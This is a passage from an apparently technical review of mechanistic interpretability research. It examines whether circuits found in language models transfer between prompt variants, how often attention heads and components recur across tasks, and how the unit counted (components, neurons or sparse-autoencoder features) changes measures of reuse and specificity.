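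Chance may also raise the overlap between circuits in sparse models. If most connections in a sparse model are unused, its circuits have fewer edges to draw on. Two random graphs of 100 edges have an expected Jaccard overlap of about 0.005 in a model with 10,000 usable edges, and about 0.11 in a model with 500. Overlap can therefore rise for all pairs of graphs, whether or not the model has merged any circuits.

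### Testing circuits on other variants

Circuits that share few edges may still work on each other's prompts. Rai and colleagues tested this with 32 variants of four tasks: 7 of IOI, 17 of entity binding, 5 of addition and 3 of sequence completion. Some variants changed the difficulty, such as by adding a third person to an IOI sentence. Others changed the sentence structure, such as from active to passive, or the vocabulary, such as by replacing a name with "Person X".

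For each variant of a task, they used averaged EAP-IG scores from 600 prompts to extract a circuit with 5% of the model's edges. They then ran the circuit on 200 test prompts from a variant that differed in only one respect. The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After leaving out tasks on which a model was too inaccurate, they had 136 usable pairs.

To decide whether the circuit of variant $i$ transfers to variant $j$, they compared it with $j$'s own circuit on the same test prompts:

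$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

Here $f(C, D)$ is the faithfulness of circuit $C$ on the prompts in $D$. The transfer fails if this shortfall exceeds a noise floor. Each variant's floor is estimated by repeatedly drawing two random resamples of its test prompts and measuring the faithfulness of its own circuit on both. The floor is the 95th percentile of the differences between the two measurements, and each pair of variants uses the larger of its two floors. The median floor was 0.056.

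| Task | Both directions transfer | One direction transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions. However, 101 of the 136 pairs came from entity binding, so the totals mostly reflect it. Without those pairs, the counts are 15, 16 and 4. The pairs are also not independent, because each circuit appears in several of them.

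The clearest example comes from entity-binding prompts that list eight objects in eight boxes and ask what one box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first box in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Overlap was 0.60 to 0.76 between circuits for neighbouring positions and 0.41 between the circuits for the first and eighth. Circuits also transferred less well to positions farther away in the list.

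This gradual decline complicates the idea of separate circuits. If the circuit for each position works fairly well on the next position but poorly on distant ones, there may be no natural boundary between them. In the same model, Rai and colleagues clustered the edge scores of single prompts and found that prompts about the eighth position mostly fell into one cluster, while prompts about the third and fourth were spread over several.

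A transfer can fail by much less than this, because any shortfall larger than the noise floor counts as a failure. On addition the floors were between 0.013 and 0.031, so a circuit that scored 0.88 where the variant's own circuit scored 0.92 would fail, even though most people would still call it a good circuit for the task.

The floor also covers only variation from the choice of test prompts, because the circuit stays fixed. If Rai and colleagues extracted the same variant's circuit again from new prompts, the circuit would also vary, so some of the smaller shortfalls may come from this extraction noise.

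### Overlap says little about transfer

Rai and colleagues also measured the edge overlap of each pair of circuits. The median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither. All circuits for a model have about the same size, so a typical pair shared 70%, 71% and 62% of its edges respectively.

The first two groups have nearly the same median overlap, with one-way pairs slightly higher. The last group's median is lower, but it contains only seven pairs. All three medians are far above the chance level of 0.026 and not far below the 0.58 that Rai and colleagues found for two extractions from the same kind of prompts. Knowing only that two circuits had an overlap of 0.5 would reveal little about whether either would work on the other's prompts.

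A small number of edges probably explains much of this. Suppose two circuits each have 50,000 edges and share 35,000. One circuit will work well on the other's variant if the 15,000 edges it lacks are mostly unimportant, but it may fail completely if they include a few hundred that carry the identity of the queried box. Jaccard overlap is the same in both cases because it counts all edges equally.

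The near-zero overlap in subject-verb agreement is much stronger evidence of a structural difference than an overlap of 0.45, but here too, only a transfer test can show how well the circuits for one group of templates work on the other group.

### What one-way transfer can show

Most of the 136 pairs transferred in exactly one direction, so the case for different circuits depends heavily on why. Rai and colleagues suggest that the mechanism for one variant may include the mechanism for the other, or that the two variants may use distinct mechanisms that partly overlap.

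Addition is an example of the first possibility. When Rai and colleagues clustered a mixture of two-number and three-number sums in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit from the three-number cluster worked on both kinds of sum, while the circuit from the two-number cluster worked only on two-number sums. The model may add the first two numbers the same way in both cases and need extra edges to include the third.

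But two separate mechanisms could produce the same result. Let $c$ be a group of edges that is enough for easy prompts, and $e$ another group that hard prompts need.

| | Extra step | Separate mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses on easy prompts | $c$ | $c$ |
| The model uses on hard prompts | $c$ and $e$ together | $e$ alone |
| Circuit extracted from easy prompts | $c$ | $c$ |
| Circuit extracted from hard prompts | $c$ and $e$ | $e$, and also $c$ because there is room |
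| Easy circuit on hard prompts | fails | fails |
| Hard circuit on easy prompts | works | works |

The right-hand column is realistic because a circuit with 5% of a large model's edges can hold much more than one mechanism, as the experiments with mixed tasks showed. If the edges in $c$ are slightly active on hard prompts, they can be included in the circuit without being necessary for those prompts.

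Ablating $c$ on hard prompts would distinguish the two cases, because the model would fail if those prompts need $c$ as a first step and succeed if $e$ alone is enough. Repeating the transfer test with much smaller circuits would also help, because they have less room for edges the model does not need.

One-way transfer shows that the circuit from one variant lacks something the other variant needs, provided that the shortfall exceeds the extraction noise. This is enough to reject the claim that a circuit from one kind of prompt automatically explains the whole task, but it cannot show how many mechanisms the model has.

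Rai and colleagues therefore treat only the seven pairs that failed in both directions as strong evidence for distinct mechanisms. Four of these were in IOI, including the change from names to "Person X" and "Person Y". The other three were in entity binding, including the pair of first and eighth positions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Even in these seven pairs, the two variants may share most of their computation but each need a different extra part, so that neither circuit works on the other's prompts. Transfer in both directions also does not prove that two variants use one mechanism, because each circuit may contain both mechanisms.

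### Families of prompts, split data or a new definition of tasks

All three groups agree that one averaged graph can hide differences between prompts, but they respond to this differently. Franco and colleagues start with the circuits of single prompts and study families of similar circuits, representing each family by its most central graph. Rai and colleagues split the dataset before they extract circuits. Wu and colleagues doubt that researchers can find a complete circuit for a task as people usually define it.

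When the graphs form a few clear groups, these recommendations lead to similar practice. For IOI in GPT-2 small, all three would support separate circuits for ABBA and BABA prompts. The recommendations diverge in cases such as Gemma-2 2B, whose graphs do not vary consistently with name order or wording, and entity binding, where the circuits change gradually with position. A representative graph describes such prompts poorly, and any split of the dataset will be partly arbitrary.

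Wu and colleagues propose defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. The boundaries between tasks would then depend on the model's computation. However, the claim that a task has one circuit would become true by definition, so no experiment could test it. Researchers would instead have to determine which prompts belong to the same task, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to do this yet.

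Overlap alone would be a poor criterion for whether two prompt variants are the same task. With a cut-off of 0.5, a typical pair from the seven in Rai and colleagues' study that transferred in neither direction would count as two tasks, but a typical pair that transferred in both directions would only narrowly count as one. Faithfulness on each other's prompts would be a more useful criterion, but it is not symmetric. In the 86 pairs with one-way transfer, only one variant's circuit covers both variants, so the definition would also need a rule for which circuit counts.

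## The view that much of every graph is general machinery

Some researchers argue that much of any graph is machinery the model uses for almost every text, and that only the rest is specific to the task. If so, overlap figures are hard to interpret. Suppose every graph has 100 edges and the same 60 appear in all of them. Two graphs for unrelated tasks that shared no other edges would have an overlap of 60/140, or 0.43. That is close to the median of 0.45 that Rai and colleagues found for variants of a single task whose circuits failed on each other's prompts.

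### Activation frequency

An early attempt to measure how often each attention head recurs came from Ferrando and Voita in 2024. Their information flow routes split a head's output into separate vectors, one for each pair of positions that the head connects. They count a head as active on a prompt if at least one of its vectors survives pruning. The head's activation frequency is the share of prompts on which it is active:

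$$\mathrm{freq}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\,G_i \text{ contains at least one vector from } h\,]$$

This measure is lenient. In the 14-token sentence about Mary and John, a head can connect up to 105 pairs of positions (including each position with itself), and a single surviving vector is enough for the head to count. A head that contributes heavily throughout the sentence and a head that contributes once can therefore both have a frequency of 1.

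On IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, several heads with a frequency near 1 were not in the circuit that Wang and colleagues had published. These heads were also active on contrast prompts with three different names, so they disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the frequencies on those prompts. For example, a head with a frequency of 0.98 on IOI prompts and 0.97 on contrast prompts would be left with 0.01. The published circuit contains some general parts too, because its previous-token heads were important on both kinds of prompt.

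The subtraction shows that these heads are active whether or not a name is repeated, but it doesn't show what they do.

### Three reasons a head can be on every route

A head may do work that is necessary for every text, such as joining the pieces of a word that the tokenizer split. It may perform one operation that many tasks use, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Or it may write large vectors, so a method that prunes by size will keep the head on every prompt, whether or not later components use those vectors.

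The last possibility follows from the proximity formula that Ferrando and Voita use. Suppose one head writes (6, 0) at the last position on every prompt, while another writes (0, 1) if the answer is "Mary" and (0, −1) if it is "John". When the answer is "Mary", the sum is (6, 1), and the heads' importances are 0.86 and 0.14. A threshold of 0.2 keeps the head whose output never changes and drops the one that determines the name.

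Contrast prompts cannot separate these explanations, because they would also remove a head that copies names if both versions of the prompt call for a name. Looking at other kinds of text and disabling the head are more informative.

| Why the head recurs | Where it is active | What happens if researchers disable it |
|---|---|---|
| It does work that every text needs | Most texts | The model gets worse at almost everything |
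| It does one operation that many tasks use | Texts that call for the operation | The model gets worse at those tasks and little else |
| It writes large vectors | Most texts | Little changes if the head's average output takes its place |

The type of ablation matters in the last row. Replacing a constant vector with its average changes nothing, but setting it to zero could do damage, because later components may depend on the constant. Backup heads can also hide the effect of any ablation.

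### Work that every text needs

Ferrando and Voita looked beyond single tasks by running Llama 2-7B on 1,000 sentences from C4, a large collection of web text. They found two types of attention head that were generally important.

A previous-token head gets more than half of its influence from the preceding token in at least 70% of cases. The model has several, and almost all were by far the most important heads in their layers. A subword-merging head brings information from earlier pieces of a word to later ones. If the tokenizer splits "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able", such a head is active at "believ" and "able" but has almost no influence at "un". These heads are in the lower layers, where they were among the most important.

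Previous-token heads are more general than subword-merging heads, because every token except the first has a predecessor but only some tokens continue a word. A subword-merging head can therefore be on the route for one prompt and not another because the tokenizer splits a word in only the first prompt.

The type of token affected the rest of the computation too. For each token, Ferrando and Voita listed the importance of every head and MLP block, then drew a two-dimensional map that placed similar lists close together. Function words such as prepositions and determiners clustered by part of speech. Nouns, verbs and other content words mostly formed one large cluster, which suggests their processing depends more on context. The first pieces of words also sat apart from later pieces on the map.

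The lists depended more on the current token than on the next one. Graphs for two prompts may therefore differ partly because the prompts contain different kinds of words, even if the model solves the task the same way. But the comparison slightly favours the current token, because the next token came from the dataset and was not always the one the model predicted.

None of this involved disabling heads, so the results alone cannot rule out that the heads write large vectors that later components do not use. This is unlikely for the subword-merging heads, because a head that always writes a large vector would also be active on the first pieces of words. It is harder to rule out for the previous-token heads.

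### Heads for code, arithmetic and languages

Other heads in Llama 2-7B were important only on certain kinds of text. Ferrando and Voita compared C4 with computer code, addition and subtraction problems, and sentences in English, Russian, Italian and Spanish. The most important heads for addition were among the least important on C4. Code, non-English text and addition each had their own heads. Addition and subtraction mostly used the same heads, but a few were active on only one of the two.

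The weights of some of these heads matched the kind of text on which they were active. Ferrando and Voita decomposed the matrix that determines what a head writes and looked up which tokens each resulting direction promotes. Two heads that were active on code promoted tokens such as "return", "function", "iOS" and "java". A head that was active on non-English text promoted word pieces in several other languages.

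They found heads for non-English text as a whole but none for individual languages, and suggested this was because Llama 2 had seen too little text in each language. In *Focusing on Language*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) did find heads for individual languages in a study of Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Aya-23-8B, a model built for 23 languages. They scored heads by how much they estimated that switching each one off would change the model's predictions, not by the size of its output.

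For each language, they took the top 2% of heads, leaving out those that were important in every language, and switched them off. In Llama-3.2-3B, this raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 2.98 to 6.47 on Indonesian text, while switching off random heads raised it to 3.00. Perplexity on English text rose less, from 8.36 to 10.01. For almost every language, perplexity rose most when that language's own heads were switched off. *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026) also reports separate heads for English and Hindi, along with heads that serve both. The difference from Llama 2 could come from the newer models' training data or from the new way of scoring heads.

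Liu and colleagues also tested the heads that were important in every language, which made up about 1% of all heads in Aya-23-8B and 5% in Llama-3.2-3B. Switching them off lowered the average score for news summaries from 78.5 to 66.2 in Aya and from 66.3 to 49.6 in Llama, and made some summaries repetitive or nonsensical. Removing the same number of random heads left the scores at 77.7 and 66.8. This difference is much better evidence that the heads are generally useful than a high activation frequency would be, although part of the damage could come from setting their outputs to zero instead of an average.

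### One operation in two tasks

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) gives the clearest early case of a shared operation. It compares IOI with the Colored Objects task in GPT-2 Medium, the next size up from GPT-2 small. A Colored Objects prompt gives one solved example, then lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. The wording has little in common with IOI, but both tasks require the model to choose among several words in the prompt and copy the right one.

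Merullo and colleagues traced both circuits backward from the output with path patching. The IOI circuit resembled the one in GPT-2 small, and the Colored Objects circuit had the same first and last steps. Duplicate token and induction heads first detect the repeated word, which is the second "pencil" in Colored Objects, and mover heads finally copy the answer. The main difference is in the middle step. The IOI circuit uses inhibition heads to steer the mover heads away from the repeated name. In Colored Objects, content gatherer heads steer them towards the right colour by passing on which object the question is about.

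Two mover heads, 15.14 and 16.15, were important in both tasks. On Colored Objects they contributed 28% and 13% of the logit difference.

Merullo and colleagues kept the top 2% of heads at each stage of the tracing and found that the IOI and Colored Objects circuits shared 25 of 32 heads, or 78%. Only the IOI circuit used the three inhibition heads and a negative mover head, and only the Colored Objects circuit used the three content gatherer heads. The 32 includes every head in either circuit, so the 78% is a Jaccard overlap.

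The researchers also traced two tasks that they expected to be less similar. The greater-than circuit shares 4 of its 18 components with Colored Objects and 3 with IOI. A circuit for naming a country's capital shares 4 of its 16 components with both. But at least half of the components in these circuits are MLP blocks, and the researchers had patched only attention heads when they traced IOI and Colored Objects. Among the heads alone, the greater-than circuit shares 4 of 9 with Colored Objects, and the capitals circuit shares 4 of 7. The four shared heads in the capitals circuit are all mover heads, which suggests that the model uses them to extract a fact about a word as well as to copy the word.

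#### Making one circuit act like the other

Shared heads might still have different functions in each task. Merullo and colleagues tested this by using the IOI circuit to repair GPT-2 Medium's performance on Colored Objects. Before the repair, the model's answer was always one of the three listed colours but was correct only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours. The negative mover head mostly attended to the first token of the prompt.

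The researchers forced these four heads to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours, as they would if Colored Objects worked like IOI. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Accuracy was 81.5% when they changed only the inhibition heads and 78.1% when they changed only the negative mover head.

The gain in accuracy is not strong evidence on its own. The researchers used the correct answer to decide where the heads should attend, and the negative mover head directly lowers the logit of any word it attends to. The response of the mover heads is more convincing, because the researchers did not alter them. These heads attended less to the wrong colours, and their average contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. This is what the IOI circuit predicts. The negative mover head cannot explain the change in heads 15.14 and 16.15, because it comes later,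 in layer 19.

The overlap shrank in larger models. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the output in each task, the two tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But five of the top IOI heads in GPT-2 XL (four mover heads and a negative mover head) behaved the same way on Colored Objects, though they weren't among the ten most important there. Larger models have more heads that can do the same job, so an operation may be general even if different heads perform it in different tasks.

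### Shared operations in newer models

Later studies of larger models have found heads that many tasks depend on. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) examined retrieval heads, defined in this study as heads that find information in the prompt and copy it. The researchers masked the top 50 and tested the models on school mathematics and on questions about a passage. The table gives scores averaged over several languages.

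| Model and task | No masking | Random heads masked | Retrieval heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 24.7 | 13.1 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, passage questions | 10.3 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 60.7 | 42.0 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, passage questions | 31.7 | 30.2 | 23.5 |

Masking retrieval heads did more damage in all four rows. But in mathematics, masking random heads also lowered Qwen's score by nearly half, so losing almost any heads seems to hurt performance on this task. The passage questions are a clearer comparison, although random heads mattered slightly more for Llama on Chinese questions. Both tasks require the model to use information from the prompt. Testing a task that needs no copying would help show whether these heads are used for one operation or are important everywhere.

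*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studied contextual entrainment, the tendency of language models to reuse material from the prompt. Earlier work had described the heads behind it as specific to each task. Searches on different relations returned different sets of heads, but the sets repeatedly shared a group of heads that also worked on unrelated kinds of relation. The type of relation mainly changed the strength of this shared group. This resembles the result in GPT-2 Medium, where circuits for two tasks shared most of their heads but differed in one step.

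Not every operation has a general head. *Failure by Interference* (2025) studied how models close brackets, using four sub-tasks that differ in the number of closing parentheses. In GPT-2 small, 11 of the 12 heads it lists worked on only one sub-task, and the other worked on two. CodeLlama, a larger model trained on code, had a head that worked on all four.

Parts can also recur across the prompts of one task without being general. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted separate circuits for common and rare tokens on literal sequence copying. The edges shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in four of the five models they tested. But every prompt required copying, so these edges could be specific to copying.

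### Heads that attend to nothing in particular

A head can also show the same attention pattern on every prompt because it is inactive. Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head still has to attend to something when no token is relevant to its function. It usually attends to an attention sink, often the first token. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) examined all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages from novels and concluded that every head needs a sink.

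Attention sinks are a problem for researchers who look for important heads by their attention patterns. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that 43% to 78% of the heads in models with about a billion parameters attend mainly to the first token. These heads ranked highest in searches for heads that track variables, and only ablating heads individually distinguished them from the ones the task needed. The information flow routes method is less prone to this mistake because it measures the vector a head moves as well as its attention weight.

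Tokens inside the text can become sinks too. Ferrando and Voita found that Llama 2-7B often treats the first full stop in a text like the beginning-of-text marker. Most layers leave the vector at this position almost unchanged, and later tokens attend to it as a second starting point. This happened even when the full stop belonged to an abbreviation, as in "St. Thomas".

### What six tasks have in common

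Li and Subramani looked for components that recur across tasks in Llama-3.2-3B by comparing its circuits for six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice task about colours, and two sets of science questions. All six circuits shared 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and only three attention heads. The model has 28 MLP blocks and 672 heads, so the shared components include half of its MLP blocks but less than 1% of its heads.

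They recorded where the three heads attended from the last position of the prompt, using 16 prompts per task:

- Head 4.10 placed 76% of its attention on the token that begins the text, which makes it an attention sink.
- Head 15.18 placed 74% on the body of the prompt. Much of this went to the tokens that mattered for the task, including 34% to the digits in addition and 47% to the names in IOI.
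- Head 9.21 divided its attention about equally between the beginning token and the body. In the multiple-choice tasks, it attended to the answer labels more than most heads did.

Large constant vectors cannot explain why these heads are in every circuit, because Li and Subramani used EAP-IG, which scores any component zero if its output is the same on the original and corrupted prompts.

It is therefore surprising to find an attention sink among the three. One possible reason is that head 4.10 does something useful at earlier positions, where Li and Subramani did not record its attention. Head 15.18 seems more likely to perform a shared operation, since it attends to the relevant tokens in several tasks. But its attention pattern does not show what information it passes on, and nobody has tested whether its output from one task would work in another.

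Li and Subramani suggest that the MLP blocks may store knowledge or convert tokens into a form that later layers can use, but they did not analyse the blocks. Each block in this model contains 8,192 neurons, so two tasks can share all 14 blocks while depending on different neurons.

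## Whether recurring parts are specific to a task, and how the unit counted changes the answer

A part can recur across the prompts of one task because that task needs it or because nearly every task does. To separate these cases, Li and Subramani measured how often parts recur within a task and how much removing them harms other tasks. They found that circuits of whole components were consistent within a task but not specific to it, while circuits of single MLP neurons were specific but not consistent.

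### Measuring reuse, necessity and specificity

The study used five models: Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3-4B. For each of the six tasks, Li and Subramani scored every node on 1,000 prompts with EAP-IG and again with relevance patching (RelP). Like EAP-IG, RelP multiplies a change in activation by a gradient, but it holds attention weights and normalisation constant when computing the gradient, among other changes. In the main results, each prompt's graph contains the top 10% of nodes, and the task circuit is the set of nodes that appear in at least half of the task's graphs.

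Reuse is the average share of a prompt's graph that belongs to the task circuit:

$$\mathrm{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_P \cap G_i|}{|G_i|}$$

Here $G_i$ is the graph of prompt $i$ and $S_P$ is the task circuit at threshold $P$. If 18 of the 24 nodes in every graph belong to the circuit, reuse is 75%.

Necessity compares the circuit with a random control set of the same size, drawn from the rest of the model. The researchers set the outputs of one set or the other to zero and measure accuracy on 200 new prompts:

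$$\mathrm{necessity} = \frac{\mathrm{acc}(\text{control removed}) - \mathrm{acc}(\text{circuit removed})}{\mathrm{acc}(\text{intact model})}$$

The specificity gap compares the circuit with those of the other five tasks. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after removing the circuit of task $B$, then

$$\mathrm{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

Suppose a model answers every addition problem correctly. Removing the addition circuit cuts its accuracy to 10%, and removing the control set cuts it to 70%, so necessity is 0.6. If removing another task's circuit cuts accuracy on addition to 12% on average, the specificity gap is 90 − 88 = 2 points. Addition then depends on its own circuit only slightly more than on the other tasks' circuits.

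### Opposite results for components and neurons

The table gives the results for all models and tasks. Reuse is a median, and the other two rows are means.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

The two scoring methods often choose different nodes, but both give high reuse and a small gap for components, and low reuse and a large gap for neurons. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros did not change this pattern. The gaps became 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

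Circuits for different tasks also overlap more when the units are components than when they are neurons. With EAP-IG, the component circuits of two tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56. The overlap between neuron circuits never exceeded 0.19, except for the two sets of science questions, which come from the same benchmark and overlapped by 0.35 to 0.56.

Boolean logic and IOI do not fit this pattern well. For Boolean logic, necessity was low with both units, but four of the five models answered only 57% to 72% of these true-or-false problems correctly, so they had little accuracy above chance to lose. On IOI, removing the neuron circuit did not change accuracy.

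### A check on overlap in Gemma 2 2B

High overlap between component circuits can follow almost automatically from their size. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, made up of 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks. A top-10% graph has 24 nodes, and with EAP-IG nearly all of them are MLP blocks, with an average of 23.7 on addition prompts.

Suppose that all 24 components in each graph are MLP blocks. Each graph leaves out only two of the 26 MLP blocks, so any two graphs share at least 22 blocks and together contain at most 26. Their Jaccard overlap is therefore at least 22/26, or about 0.85, even if the prompts have nothing in common. The usual chance formula, which treats all components as equally likely, gives 0.05.

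Li and Subramani found overlaps of 0.62 to 1.00 between tasks in the two Gemma models, with identical circuits for IOI and Boolean logic. These overlaps are remarkable compared with 0.05, but not with 0.85. They show that MLP blocks score highly on every task, but they provide little evidence about whether the tasks have anything else in common.

By the same arithmetic, the reuse figures for Gemma 2 2B, 91% to 100% depending on the task, are no evidence of consistency. If each graph contained 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, chosen at random, every block would appear in about 92% of the graphs. The consensus set at 50% would then contain all 26 blocks, and reuse would be 100%.

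Stricter thresholds are more informative because random selection would almost certainly leave no block in the consensus set at 95% or above. At a threshold of 100%, component reuse with EAP-IG averaged 38.5% across all five models, so some components recur on every prompt.

### Removing most of a model

The size of the circuits also affects the removal tests. The EAP-IG circuits for the two Gemma models contain between 19 and 24 of the 26 MLP blocks. A model that has lost this many blocks will probably fail at any task, whichever task's circuit the researchers removed. The specificity gap would then be close to zero even if some of the blocks were needed for only one task.

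The necessity score has a related problem. Its control set is supposed to have the same mix of heads and MLP blocks as the circuit, but at most seven MLP blocks are left to choose from, so the control set must be mostly heads. Part of the score may therefore only reflect that removing heads harms a model less than removing MLP blocks.

Component circuits seem to be unspecific partly because they make up so much of the model. RelP allows a partial check of this, because its circuits for the Gemma models contain only 4 to 13 blocks. Those circuits have specificity gaps of 13.1 and 13.7 points, although their necessity is only 0.11 and 0.08. In the other three models, RelP circuits contain more than half of the MLP blocks for most tasks, and the gaps are between −1.0 and 1.1 points.

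Removing a neuron circuit changes far less of the model than removing a component circuit. In Gemma 2 2B, the component circuit for addition includes 24 MLP blocks, which hold 92% of the model's 239,616 neurons. The neuron circuit for addition has 851 neurons, or 0.4%. When these 851 neurons were removed, the model lost all of its accuracy on addition. When another task's neuron circuit was removed, addition, the colour task and the science questions lost only 26% to 31% of their accuracy on average. This is good evidence that a small set of neurons can matter much more to one task than to others.

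The comparison between neurons and components changes both the unit and the amount removed. Circuit size affects specificity for both units. When the researchers kept the top 30% of neurons in each graph instead of 10%, the average gap for EAP-IG neuron circuits fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points. When they kept only the top 1% of components, the circuit for addition became specific in most models. A fairer test would remove the same share of the model for each unit.

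### Why few neurons recur

Reuse also depends on how many trivial nodes a graph contains. Suppose that every addition prompt depends on the same 1,000 neurons in Gemma 2 2B. A top-10% graph has about 24,000 neurons, so the other 23,000 would only bring the graph up to size and could vary freely from prompt to prompt. If they did, reuse would be about 4%, even though the mechanism was the same for every prompt.

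If this were the whole explanation, reuse should be much higher in smaller graphs. For addition, it is somewhat higher. The consensus set has 851 neurons when each graph has about 24,000, and 348 when each has about 2,400, so its largest possible share of a graph rises from 4% to 15%. On the other five tasks, the share rose by at most about three percentage points. In the smaller graphs, only the colour task exceeded 15%, at about a third. So most of the highest-scoring neurons also change from prompt to prompt.

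A model can use the same mechanism on two prompts even when different neurons are involved. For example, the neurons that respond to the digits in "47 + 63" may differ from those that respond to the digits in "12 + 30", although the model adds both pairs the same way. Li and Subramani also point to superposition, the tendency of networks to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, which means two tasks can use the same component for different purposes.

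### Parts that only one task uses

For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani also removed three sets of components, one set at a time: those shared by both circuits, those found only in the first, and those found only in the second. For this test they used components that appeared in every prompt's graph.

Removing the shared components caused the largest drop on every task except addition. Removing components found in only one task's circuit usually harmed other tasks at least as much as that task. On Boolean logic, IOI and the colour task, removing these task-specific components did little more damage than removing a random set. The researchers suggest that they are either noise from the scoring method or relevant parts that cannot support the task alone.

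Addition was the exception. Removing its own components reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by an average of 25% on the other tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly every addition graph contains all 28 MLP blocks, while graphs for the harder science questions contain an average of 17. The components that only addition uses therefore probably include whole MLP blocks that other tasks can partly do without.

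#### Heads and MLP blocks in Llama-3.2-3B

The 17 components shared by all six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B are 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. Each circuit contains 16 to 28 MLP blocks and 29 to 46 heads. The shared blocks are therefore nearly all the MLP blocks in the circuits that have the fewest, whereas most heads in each circuit are missing from at least one other task's circuit.

The small specificity gap may therefore come mainly from the MLP blocks. The study removed heads and MLP blocks together, so it cannot show whether a circuit's heads alone would be specific.

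This limits one of the study's broader arguments. Li and Subramani note that Merullo and colleagues treated the 78% overlap between IOI and Colored Objects as evidence of a shared algorithm. They object that a shared component may be one that every task needs, since even addition and science questions have overlapping circuits. This is a fair objection to relying on the percentage alone. But the 78% covers only heads, and general usefulness would not explain why the mover heads responded as the IOI circuit predicted when Merullo and colleagues changed the attention of other heads.

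### Reuse during training

A model can also have consistent graphs before it can do the task. Li and Subramani extracted component graphs from ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B's training on about 4 trillion tokens. They used EAP-IG, 500 prompts per task and a consensus threshold of 95%.

Reuse was highest within the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task. Most of the decline came between 76 billion and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main training phase, reuse was 19% to 26% on IOI and 19% or less on the other tasks.

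For most of that phase, the model was close to chance on addition, the science questions and the colour task, so its graphs for these tasks were most alike when it could not solve them. The high reuse must therefore come from something other than a method for getting the right answer, perhaps from a few components that affect every prediction in a partly trained model.

The last phase used selected training data and raised accuracy on the colour task from 38% to 98%. Reuse rose to 30–33% on that task but fell to 7% on IOI. Graphs can therefore become more consistent as a model learns a task, but this phase did not make them more consistent in general.

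### Features instead of neurons

Features might avoid the problems of both units, since each is supposed to represent one recognisable concept. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to express a vector as a combination of a few features. Each autoencoder takes the residual stream after one layer as its input.

Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons in the same model. Most of the difference comes from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. As a share of the original accuracy, the specificity gap was 28.3% for features and 29.7% for neurons. Feature circuits did as well as neuron circuits with about a tenth as many units, averaging 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons. Dictionaries with four times as many features did not raise reuse on the three tasks where the researchers tried them.

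The IOI result helps explain why recurring parts can be unimportant. Removing the 256 features that appeared in at least half of the IOI graphs left accuracy at 100%. But removing each prompt's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by at least 12, making the name over 100,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts.

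The model may select the name in the same way each time but use different features for "Mary" and "Kelly". A rule that counts exact matches would discard both features, so a consensus circuit could omit the part of the computation that researchers most want to explain.

### Features that recur when the target is a concept

The graphs so far explain which word the model predicts next. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* instead uses attribution graphs to explain the score of a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept in the residual stream. The study built these graphs in Gemma 2 2B for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, then looked for features whose presence in a graph predicted the probe's score on that prompt.

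Across 100 prompts per concept, the best predictors appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. The study describes them as a shared core surrounded by features that vary from prompt to prompt. Choosing features by how well they predict favours this result, because a feature that appears in only one or two graphs cannot predict much about the rest. The ratio is also hard to interpret without the underlying rate. If a random feature appeared in 2% of graphs, one that appeared six times as often would still be missing from 88%.

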